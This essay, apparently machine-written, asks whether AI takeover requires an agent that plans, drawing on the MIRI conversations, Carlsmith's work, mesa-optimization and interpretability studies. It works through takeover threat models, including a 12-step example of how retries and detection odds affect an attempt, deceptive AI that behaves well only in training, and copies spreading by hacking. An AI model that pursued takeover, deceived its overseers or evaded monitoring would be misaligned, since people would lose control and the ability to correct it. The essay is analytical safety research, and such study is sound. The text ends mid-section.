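# Does an AI takeover require an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions?

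## What counts as takeover, and what counts as predicting consequences

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, usually through a deliberate and fairly sudden attempt. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. Researchers today disagree about how likely a takeover is and what kind of AI system could cause one. Some argue that disempowering humanity would take a long chain of actions that no AI system had practised in training, and that only an AI that can predict the consequences of its actions could put such a chain together. Others reply that learned habits, human planners or years of handing decisions to machines could have the same result without such an AI.

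Whether takeover requires an AI that plans affects which safety work is worth doing. If it does, researchers could remove much of the danger by detecting planning inside trained models or by training capable models that lack it. Otherwise, takeover could still happen in other ways even if a developer showed that a model contains no planning. Much of the dispute also depends on what "takeover" and "predict" mean, and both words are used loosely.

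### Attempt and outcome

Takeover usually involves an attempt by an AI system. Disempowerment means that humans can no longer steer their future, for whatever reason. It could happen without any AI system trying to take over, and an AI system could also try to take over and fail.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, covers both possibilities under the heading "loss of control", which it defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. In active loss of control, AI systems act against human oversight, for instance by disabling monitoring or hiding what they do. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they have come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. The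 chapter on loss of control mentions the passive kind only in a footnote, so its statement that loss of control would likely require AI systems to execute complex multi-step plans over long periods applies only to active scenarios.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the boundary elsewhere. It counts both kinds, including gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces their labour and judgement step by step, with no coordinated attempt by AI. It also lists a case that doesn't fit neatly into either kind, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. The loss then begins with a human decision, though the released system may go on to pursue goals without human help.

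In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) had a much narrower scope. They considered only active loss of control by power-seeking AI that no human intended, so their conclusion does not apply to passive routes. They graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in models released up to mid-2025. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. Their review cannot show that a goal-directed system is necessary, because they drew the eight properties from threat models that assume one.

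A definition can also settle the question too early. If "takeover" means that an AI tries to take over, the definition already assumes that the AI pursues goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, illustrates the difference that trying makes with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the cleaners. Carlsmith expects AI systems that do not seek power to do less damage, because the power they already have limits the harm and people would have time to notice and correct it. His later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, treats planning as a prerequisite for successful takeover-seeking. Both arguments concern attempts. If takeover is instead defined by its outcome, a critic could object that the power AI systems already have may not limit the harm much, since institutions might hand over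 a great deal of power before anything visibly goes wrong.

### Policies, world models and planners

Machine-learning researchers use "policy" for anything that maps a situation (and a goal, if the system has one) to an action, however the mapping works. Thermostats and chess grandmasters both have policies. A world model is information that can be used to predict the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. The rules of chess are a world model of the board, because a position and a legal move together determine the next position. A system can have a world model without using it to choose actions, as when a chess player knows the rules perfectly but makes whatever move looks familiar.

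Look-ahead means choosing an action by working out, at the moment of choice, what it and its alternatives would lead to. A system is a planner if look-ahead over several steps drives its behaviour. Carlsmith's term "agentic planning" is similar. It means that a system uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. A language model that writes a good business plan on request is not doing agentic planning unless it writes the plan to further its own objectives. MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, qualifies, but thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies, because its complex and flexible tactics over long stretches of the strategy game StarCraft do not show whether it represents the long-term results of its moves.

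*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal process, so a system's behavior alone can't settle whether it is one. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is also a search, over the settings of a neural network, and it may sometimes produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a trained model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below").

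Carlsmith's looser standard requires no explicit objective function, only a process close enough to planning that one can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a planner. A system could meet this standard without being a mesa-optimizer. For example, AlphaZero could meet it even though programmers wrote its search procedure by hand, so the search was not learned. The strict definition is also hard to apply, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, because nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer" and researchers can see only a little of what happens inside large networks.

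### Where the prediction can sit

Many arrangements can produce behaviour that looks foresighted. For example, a cook who wants pasta and sauce ready together sets a big pot of water to boil before chopping the onions. If the cook started with the onions, the sauce would dry out while the water heated.

The cook might picture doing the steps in either order and see that the sauce dries out in one of them. The AI counterpart is simulation inside the network, where the model computes the results of candidate actions before it produces any output. Researchers have begun to test for something similar on a small scale. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. A model could choose the rhyme in advance and build the line towards it, or improvise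 word by word and find a rhyme at the end. They counted the model as planning only if an internal feature pointed to a later word before the model reached it, and if suppressing that feature changed the very next word, changed something in between, and removed the later word.

Earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B also produced a rhyme ("A tasty treat, a crunchy habit"), but Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both conditions. One model planned and the other improvised on the same task, which supports the case for examining models' internal workings. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that such unspoken planning grew with size across Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although even the large ones seldom planned far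 ahead in rhyming couplets. All of these experiments tested how a model plans a few words of its own text, not the different and harder task of predicting how people or institutions will respond to an action.

A cook can also plan on paper, noting that the water will boil at ten past seven and the sauce will be ready at half past. Language models do something similar when they write out their reasoning before acting. The network has to produce only one step at a time and can read back what it has written, so the chain of predictions is in the text. The AI is still looking ahead, but a researcher who searched only the network's internal activity for long simulated futures could miss this. Someone reading the text might notice it.

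A cook may also put the water on first without knowing why, having learned only that dinners begun that way have tended to turn out better. A stored value is a similar learned number. It records how well things tend to go after an action, and a system can use it without working out why. A deep Q-network, a standard design in reinforcement learning, learns such a number for each available action and takes the action with the highest one. But the network may do more than this internally. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network of this type trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search to get its numbers right.

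The foresight can also come from outside the cook. A recipe lists the steps in order because its writer worked out the timing, and an AI system that follows a person's step-by-step plan likewise relies on that person's foresight. Training can also produce the right order. An apprentice whose teacher complains after every dried-out sauce will end up reaching for the pot first, even if neither of them thinks about timing.

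*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* offers a toy model of when training can carry this load. Suppose that the training process has a total of P units of optimization to spend, and that the world contains N situations, each needing an entirely different policy. Building a model that can do x units of search for itself costs f(x) units of training. The remainder gets spread across all the situations, whereas the model's own search applies in full to whichever situation it meets. The optimization that reaches each situation is then

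(P − f(x)) / N + x

With N situations, giving the trained model one more unit of search is worthwhile as long as building it takes less than N units of training. This condition is much easier to meet with a billion situations than with ten, so the analysis implies that varied environments favour mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable simplifications. The most important is the assumption that no two situations share anything. If they did, tuning for one situation would help in others, and search would have less of an advantage.

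Feedback can also take the place of prediction. A cook who adds salt, tastes the sauce and adds a little more doesn't need to know in advance how much it will take. An AI agent in an act-observe loop works the same way, using the result of each step to choose the next. This works well when errors show up quickly and can be corrected, but badly when a single step can do irreversible damage.

The claim that takeover requires prediction can therefore mean that something must predict consequences, that the AI itself must predict them, or that the AI must do so by simulating them inside its network. Each arrangement meets a different set of these conditions.

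| Source of the foresight | In the kitchen | Something looks ahead | The AI looks ahead | It does so by simulation inside its network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation in the network | The cook pictures both orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written-out prediction | Timings on an envelope | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Stored values | Water-first dinners went better | No | No | No |
| Other people | A recipe | Yes | No | No |
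| The training process | Repeated correction | Not necessarily | No | No |

### Heuristics and plans

Real systems don't divide as sharply as the table suggests. Carlsmith explains why in a footnote that compares pulling a hand off a hot stove with planning a trip. The first looks like a reflex, a bare "if this, then that", and much of human life may resemble it more than people suppose. But he points out that all complex thought consists of many much simpler steps of that kind, so showing that a behaviour is made of heuristics (rules of thumb) does not show that it differs from planning a trip. He finds the usual contrast between heuristics and more systematic thought under-specified, and treats similarity to human planning as a matter of degree that depends partly on how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are.

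A planner could be made of learned patterns, so the common sceptical argument that a language model only applies such patterns doesn't rule out the danger of takeover. A long routine can also be a string of reflexes, which weakens the common inference, among people who fear takeover, that a system must be planning because its behaviour is long or polished.

One test for prediction is to change an action's consequences and see whether the agent adjusts before experiencing the new ones. Suppose someone tells the cook that the new hob boils water in two minutes. A cook who looks ahead will delay the water that same evening, while a cook who relies on stored values will keep to the old order until a few overcooked dinners have lowered its value. The test is imperfect because a cook who had learned from many kitchens to start the water late on fast hobs would pass without looking ahead. A convincing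 version needs a change that past experience did not cover.

### What "novel" can mean

The argument that takeover requires a planning AI depends on this kind of unfamiliarity. Its premise is that the AI would take over through a series of actions it never practised in training. "Never practised" can mean at least three things.

- A single act may be new. The cook uses a pressure cooker for the first time, or an AI system exploits a type of software flaw that appears nowhere in its training.
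- The acts may be familiar and their order new. The cook has boiled, fried and baked, but never in the sequence that tonight's dish requires. An AI agent may have sent emails, written code and made payments many times without ever combining them towards one end.
- A familiar act may take place at a new scale. Boiling water for four hundred guests involves the same motions as boiling it for four, but the pot may need an hour and the old timing fails. An AI system that ranks job applicants for one firm and one that does so for most of a country's employers perform the same act with very different effects.

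These kinds of novelty differ in how much they require of a system. To produce a new act, the system must find something outside its repertoire. To produce a new order, it needs some way to combine acts already in its repertoire. It may not need to learn anything to act at a new scale, because the only change may be how widely people use it.

One event can also fit more than one of these descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues cite humans building computers as behaviour completely novel to evolution, the process that shaped human brains. That is plainly right about the finished project, but nearly all the hand movements involved are old and only their order is new. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number N in their toy model likewise depends on the level at which one divides the environment into instances. A chain of actions leading to takeover could be unprecedented as a whole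 and still consist almost entirely of emails, payments and code that AI agents produce every day.

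## The argument that takeover needs an agent that looks ahead

Some AI safety researchers argue that if no AI system has practised a takeover in training, an AI attempting one would have to work out the right sequence of actions in advance. Their argument has four premises.

1. Training never rewards a takeover, so an AI system cannot have learned the sequence by repeating it.
2. The sequence is long, and most sequences of the same length lead nowhere.
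3. People resist. They revoke access, investigate odd transactions and change their defences, so a routine that worked last month may fail today.
4. A failed attempt may not be repeatable, because people who notice one will try to shut the system down.

If all four hold, an agent is unlikely to find the sequence through rehearsal or trial and error. The remaining option is to predict where each possible action would lead and choose accordingly.

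The premises directly support only the claim that something must look ahead. The conclusion that the AI must do it also requires assuming that no person supplies the plan. The conclusion that the AI must simulate the future inside its network further requires ruling out systems that write their predictions down and read them back.

Much of this reasoning comes from conversations published in late 2021 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke with two other AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The fourth premise differs slightly from what they said. Yudkowsky told Ngo in September 2021 that certain dangerous things must go right on the first try, but he meant human efforts to make dangerous AI systems safe, not an AI system's own attempt at takeover. People may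 well prevent a second attempt if they recognise the first. But a failed login or a rejected payment often attracts no attention, and a program can try again from another account.

### Twelve steps with twenty options each

An invented example shows how much each premise matters. Suppose a takeover takes 12 steps, and an agent has 20 options at each step, only one of which is right. Nobody knows the real numbers.

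If the agent picks all 12 actions at random and learns only at the end whether they worked, there are 20^12 possible sequences, so it will succeed about once in 4 × 10^15 tries. With three right options at every step, it would still succeed only about once in 8 billion tries.

Now suppose the agent learns after each step whether its choice was right, and can try again if it was wrong. It then needs 10.5 tries per step on average, or about 126 for the whole chain. Feedback alone makes the impossible search easy, without the agent forecasting anything.

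Resistance makes the search harder again. Suppose that each wrong try carries a chance d that people notice the agent and stop it for good. The right option is equally likely to be the first, the second or the twentieth that the agent tries, so its chance of getting through one step is

[1 − (1 − d)^20] / (20d)

If d is 1%, the agent gets through each step about 91% of the time and completes all 12 steps about 32% of the time. If d is 5%, these figures fall to about 64% and 0.5%. Feedback can therefore replace forecasting only where mistakes do little harm.

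Learned habits could also get an agent through the chain without look-ahead. If its habits pick the right option 90% of the time at each step, it will complete the chain 28% of the time with no second tries. If it can also try the other 19 options after a wrong pick, it will succeed about 63% of the time, even if each mistake has a 5% chance of ending the attempt.

The 90% assumption is generous. Habits that are right half the time would complete the 12 steps only once in 4,096 attempts, and even habits that are right 90% of the time would complete a 60-step chain only about 0.2% of the time without retries. But errors compound for planners too. An agent that forecasts each step correctly 90% of the time and cannot correct itself also finishes the 12 steps 28% of the time. In this example, success depends on how often the agent is right, and looking ahead is only one way of being right.

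The dispute is about whether an AI system would have such reliable habits for the steps of a takeover. Proponents of the necessity argument can say that habits come from practice, and that the system would have had little practice at the steps where people are actively trying to stop it. Critics can say that the steps may be familiar acts in a new order, so the system may have practised each of them but never the whole sequence.

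### Rulebooks and search

In emails with Yudkowsky in November 2021, Shah summarised the case against habits for a newsletter. He wrote that an AI system would need high-impact plans either to destroy the world or to stop others from destroying it. On this account, the simplest way to get such plans is to forecast what might happen, consider possible obstacles and search for ways around them, and plans made without this kind of reasoning go wrong very quickly. "Long lists of shallow heuristics", as he described the deep learning systems of the time, are therefore unlikely to be enough.

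Yudkowsky explained the argument to Ngo by comparing an agent with a book of regulations. Someone who doesn't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly may write rules instead, hoping that obeying them will produce the same result. But the world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. Yudkowsky argued that a rulebook that worked would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". An agent that observes its situation, models it and searches for an action does not need to store all those rules.

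This comparison works best against rules that someone has to write separately for each case. A neural network's habits, by contrast, carry over to similar cases, so the number of habits it needs depends on how much the cases have in common. In their toy model, Hubinger and colleagues assumed that the cases have nothing in common. Yudkowsky's point therefore depends on whether the steps of a takeover resemble things an AI system has already done.

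Yudkowsky also objected to Shah's summary calling this his "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He rejected the suggestion that an AI could safely do humanity's alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) as long as it was narrow. He replied that such a system would be dangerous because its work was so powerful, whatever method it used. His views are therefore weak support for the claim that takeover requires one particular internal process.

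Yudkowsky's notion of search is broader than look-ahead. In this debate, "consequentialism" means selecting actions by their results, and has little to do with the moral theory of the same name. Yudkowsky called a cat a "baby consequentialist" because it catches mice in many surroundings. He did not claim that cats picture the future, but suggested that when a cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and these changes affect its next hunt. He also imagined a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. Such a machine has no mind, but its outputs would be just as dangerous as those of a planner trying to make paperclips.

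Neither example involves look-ahead as defined earlier. The cat relies on past correction, and the time machine doesn't predict anything. They support the claim that some strong process must select actions by their results, but not that the AI itself must do this when it chooses. Yudkowsky came closest to this second claim when he said that humans search more explicitly than cats, and that this is part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not. That makes it plausible that unusual achievements need planning. But humans also have language, writing and large organisations, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from planning.

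If selection by results is what makes a system dangerous, separating the planner from whoever acts may not help much. Ngo raised the case of a system that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky answered that a plan is itself a path through time towards an outcome, and that it makes little difference whether the system sends instructions to a laboratory directly or a person copies them into an email. Ngo then described a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but noted that someone could give the planner a description of the real world as its next hypothetical problem.

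*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, illustrates this with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which is asked for a plan to cure cancer. According to the Wentworth character, most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values. The difficulty therefore lies in picking a good plan from an enormous number of candidates, even if the oracle never acts. If this is right, an AI with no aims of its own could do the looking ahead that leads to a disaster nobody intended.

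The claim about "most plans" is hard to assess, though. No one has counted the possible plans, and a real oracle would not be equally likely to suggest each one. An oracle that learned from human writing would tend to suggest the kinds of plans humans make, many of which don't involve seizing a lot of resources.

### How much agency a hard task needs

Ngo agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but he doubted that an AI must be so consequentialist to do hard intellectual work. In the September conversation, he noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Human brains evolved in conditions that rewarded survival and power, and training on mathematics or science pushes a network much less toward pursuing those goals. An AI system might therefore understand the world better than people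 do but remain worse than them at pursuing goals in it.

Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked by combining a great many memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that simply adding layers to such a network would lead to general intelligence. He allowed that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining patterns learned from practice with an enormous search, but he did not think any such proof would save the world. He thought science was different because it requires a model of the real world and often experiments, and designing an experiment is itself a form of planning.

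Ngo also described an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but lose track of its task after a week or a month, because it had never needed long-term memory. Such an agent would look ahead and still be unable to complete a takeover. Yudkowsky doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that TransformerXL, an earlier language model, had trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and still worked at about 4,000. He would not have been surprised by a further tenfold extension. Ngo would have been a little surprised, but expected it to happen eventually. Their disagreement was partly about how far abilities extend beyond training, which experiments can measure.

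A comment on the oracle dialogue, evidently by Ngo, asked where a hard task begins to require a dangerous agent. The comment replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks:

- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics
- founding a billion-dollar company
- taking over the United States
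- taking over the galaxy

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* uses the same wording of the argument for every task on the list. The argument fails for chess, because programs beat grandmasters by searching through board positions and have no wider agency. The commenter conceded, for the sake of discussion, that it works for the galaxy. But the argument gives no way to tell where between chess and the galaxy tasks begin to require an agent. Another reader suggested that whether a task requires one depends on how difficult the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a company are both difficult, but the proof is isolated, while the company is closely tied to other people's behaviour.

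Takeover is at the far end of the list on both counts, so uncertainty about the middle does little to weaken the necessity argument. Ngo's doubts mainly concern whether AI could do valuable work before it became able to take over. The discussion is also somewhat circular. The same commenter wrote that agency means something close to being comparatively good at world-takeover tasks. If so, it is unsurprising that takeover requires agency, and we learn little from the claim about how an agent has to work internally.

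In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how much evidence supports the theory of consequentialism. Ngo said that powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, an idea from Yudkowsky's earlier writing about AI. AI then advanced quickly without it, largely because developers used far more computing power. Yudkowsky answered that his argument about self-improvement had not been wrong, but that something else had happened first. Ngo wanted to see the theory of consequentialism make successful predictions in advance, as good scientific theories do. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He offered an everyday prediction that a person who wants money and finds one way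 of making it blocked by a regulation will look for another.

Neither of his two examples shows whether look-ahead is necessary. Humans use both habits and forecasts, so their success does not show which was responsible. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without forecasting, but it had billions of years, and countless failures did not stop it. An AI system attempting a takeover against alert people would have neither advantage. If it could fail often with little harm to its chances, the example of natural selection would count against the argument that look-ahead is necessary.

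Shah disagreed with Yudkowsky about how abruptly planning would emerge. He accepted that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, but he expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced such plans. He thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between a large collection of heuristics and a system that plans. If Shah is right, researchers may never find a moment when an AI begins to look ahead. Its heuristics would cover more situations and longer stretches of time with each generation, and the question would become how much planning a takeover requires.

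### Four prerequisites for trying

Carlsmith's essay on power-seeking is more specific. It lists four prerequisites concerning how an AI plans and acts, and treats the AI's goals and incentives separately.

- It must be capable of planning, which means that it can search over plans for achieving some outcome, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out.
- Planning must actually drive its behaviour in the case at hand, which the ability to write plans on request does not guarantee.
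- Its later behaviour must be coherent enough to carry out the plan. People often fail at this, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day.
- Its search must include plans for takeover. This requires enough knowledge of the world to see that such plans exist and what they would bring.

An agent can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Ngo's forgetful scientist would meet the first two but not the third. An ordinary assistant might fail the fourth. Someone who goes to fetch coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the case in which an AI overlooks a takeover plan it would have chosen, much as a person without a conscience might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour. He suggests that developers might be able to stop a takeover attempt at this stage if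 they could filter the plans an AI considers.

Carlsmith assumes from the start that an AI counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. Seeking takeover therefore requires looking ahead by definition, but the definition doesn't cover disempowerment that no AI seeks. Carlsmith also acknowledges in a footnote that AI systems might begin by seeking a little more freedom, a few more resources or better odds of survival, though he expects them to aim directly at takeover at some point. Unlike his definition, that expectation is a claim about the world that evidence could overturn.

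Looking ahead can also make a takeover less likely, because an AI that foresees failure may decide not to try. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, leaving the world alone would look more attractive. So Carlsmith thinks the classic argument relies heavily on AI systems being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. An agent running on habits would not weigh the risk, so it might begin a dangerous course of action that a careful planner would avoid, although it would also be less able to recover when something went wrong.

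### Planning without lasting goals

Even an AI that plans well may have no standing goal that a takeover would serve. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, illustrates this with a rat trained to press a lever three steps away when it hears a note. If someone moves the lever six steps away, the rat will probably walk six steps and press it, not take three steps and paw at the air. It makes sense to say the rat has a goal, because its behaviour adapts. But this goal is tied to the laboratory setting, and nothing in the rat's behaviour implies that it wants one fixed thing in every place and at all times.

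The essay predicts that AI systems will be flexible in this sense and will plan for whatever a user requests. It casts doubt on a stronger assumption, called Consequentialist Planning, which has two parts. First, training gives an AI preferences about the state of the world that stay the same across contexts and extend beyond the current training episode (one run of a training task). Second, the AI chooses its outputs because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences.

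Two well-known takeover stories depend on the stronger assumption. In the first, which the essay takes from the researcher Evan Hubinger, an AI behaves well during training only because doing so will help it reach its own long-term goal. In the second, from Ajeya Cotra, an AI learns to value reward itself and later takes over to secure more of it. The essay compares the deceptive AI in the first story with an idealised assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Both must understand their tasks and plan for them. The deceptive AI also needs a lasting goal that does not improve its performance in training, so it is not obvious that training would produce such a goal.

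This leaves the common argument that many more possible goals would make an AI deceptive than would make it honest. The essay answers with a joke by Quintin Pope, another researcher, about an image generator that could secretly draw a llama in its early layers and delete it before producing the picture the user wanted. There are many possible llamas and only one network that does the job directly, but no one takes this as a reason to expect secret llamas. The number of possibilities matters only if there is already some reason to think that training favours them.

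The essay also reconstructs a three-part reply from Yudkowsky's remarks in the MIRI conversations. First, an AI that reliably behaves well must contain some mechanism that selects good outputs over bad ones across contexts. Second, if the AI does useful work, this selection must take account of effects beyond the current episode. Third, a system that searches effectively for high-scoring results will behave roughly as if it were maximising one consistent measure of value, which amounts to having a lasting goal.

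The author accepts much of the first two parts but rejects the conclusion. Suppose that an AI helps one user to be on time for a meeting next Thursday and helps another to investigate a scientific question. Each task involves results after the conversation ends, and a single standard, such as "do what the user asks, within ethical limits", may guide the AI in both. But the outcomes it pursues come from the prompts. The mistake, on this view, is to confuse two statements:

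- For every episode, there is some outcome that the AI pursues.
- There is some outcome that the AI pursues in every episode.

The first does not imply the second, just as every guest at a party can want a drink without all wanting the same one. The third part of the reply has a similar weakness. An observer can always find, after the fact, some measure of value that fits a system's behaviour, but this does not show that the system contains such a measure or uses it to choose.

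The same distinction limits a common argument that AI systems will protect their goals. An AI has some reason to keep its goal intact, because doing so usually makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But someone who wants money also has some reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, and most people who want money don't, because they care about other things too. Likewise, an AI that mainly cared about helping people within certain limits might let a user change its task.

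All this bears on how likely a planning AI is to attempt a takeover. It doesn't affect the claim that a takeover would need planning, because the author assumes throughout the essay that AI systems will plan. In reply to a comment, the author said that the case applies only to the two takeover stories and that AI poses other risks that don't depend on them.

Another reader argued that takeover might not need lasting goals either. The reader imagined an AI whose goals depend entirely on its context. Because of a typo, a page of instructions tells one copy to make as many paperclips as possible. That copy breaks into other computers and gives new copies the same page, so the goal survives in the text even though no copy carries it from one task to the next. An AI that can hack might also extend its own episode for as long as it likes. The example is speculative, but it shows a gap in the sceptical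 case, because a goal can persist in files, messages or instructions as well as in a network's weights. An agent that plans well for a temporary goal could also do lasting damage. The AI in this scenario still has to look ahead, but it doesn't need a permanent goal.

### Proposals and models that use the premise

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They defined these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those that they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. They argued that safety tests of such agents would be either dangerous or uninformative, since an advanced agent might behave well only because it recognised a test.

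Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain observations and answer questions about them, with explicit estimates of its own uncertainty, but would not act in the world to pursue goals. The aim is to keep a powerful ability to predict without the agency that makes prediction dangerous. Yudkowsky's objection to oracles applies here. If a user asks the system which actions would bring about some result, its answers may amount to a plan. How much protection the design offers would then depend on the questions people ask and what they do with the answers.

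Neither proposal depends on the claim that takeover requires a planner. Restricting planners is justified if they are a major source of danger. The claim does matter for estimating how much risk would remain if the restrictions worked perfectly.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) treat intent as a requirement for human extinction, the most extreme outcome. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, their study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found no case in which AI would definitely pose an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out. They thought an AI would need an objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human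 maintenance. Having an objective is not the same as looking ahead, but it is hard to see how an AI could pursue this one through so many obstacles without planning. The finding does not extend to disempowerment, which people could survive.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, presents a chain of six conditions as jointly sufficient for a rapid catastrophe. A superintelligent agent must exist. It must already know what it needs to know or be able to learn it quickly. It must quickly turn this knowledge into control over something capable of catastrophic damage, and the knowledge and control together must make it competent to cause a catastrophe. Finally, that competence must quickly be misused. Sufficient conditions leave open whether a catastrophe could happen in some other way. Luuk does not list planning as a condition,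 although quickly turning knowledge into control might well involve it.

Luuk's simulations put numbers on part of the problem that the 12-step example illustrates. An agent searches through hypotheses, of which a share r is productive. With probability b, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best productive one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking well at each step is therefore

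b + (1 − b)r

If one hypothesis in 20 is productive, an agent with b = 0.9 picks well 90.5% of the time, and one with b = 0.1 does so 14.5% of the time, so the first is about six times as fast. However rare productive hypotheses are, it can be at most nine times as fast, which is the ratio of the two values of b. Luuk's model also gives every test a fixed duration that intelligence cannot shorten. In the simulated physical setting, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. When agents had to wait for authorisation at some points, the highly intelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one in the digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

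The intelligent agent in this model picks whatever offers the best immediate gain, without planning several steps ahead. The formula does not specify whether it recognises good options by forecasting or by habit. Mistakes in the model only lose the agent time and never cause people to shut it down, so the simulations leave out the risk that made trial and error unpromising in the 12-step example. Luuk describes the simulations as an illustration of the framework, not as a model of deployed AI systems.

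Luuk also recognises a route to great harm in which intelligence and understanding hardly matter. Leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have caused enormous damage because they controlled its budgets, officials and coercive institutions. An AI system with comparable authority could do the same through poor decisions. It would not need the long and difficult chain of actions that the necessity argument describes, because people would already have given it the power that a takeover is supposed to win.

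## What the theorems about world models prove

The argument that takeover needs a planning AI rests mostly on thought experiments and on comparisons with cats, humans and evolution. A few theorems give firmer answers to a related question, which is what an agent must have learned about its environment if it reliably achieves goals there. Their conclusions are about world models and don't establish that a capable AI system must plan. Several of their assumptions also fit an attempted takeover poorly.

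### Regulators, axioms and loops

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, known by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the theorem proves much less than the slogan suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response to the same state. The theorem then counts this policy as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic. A pump that always runs at one speed could therefore count as a model of the tank whose level it keeps steady, even though its speed doesn't depend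 on how full the tank is.

Representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, have a different weakness. They show that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms of rationality, an observer can describe the agent as maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs, but those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random.

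In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of acting and perceiving without any internal representation of the world. Many later AI systems seem to support him, because developers trained them to act without training them to predict. Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this approach can produce agents that handle a wide range of goals.

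### Environments, goals and failure rates

In these theorems, the environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. A world model here means an estimate of these probabilities with limited error. The theorems assume that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

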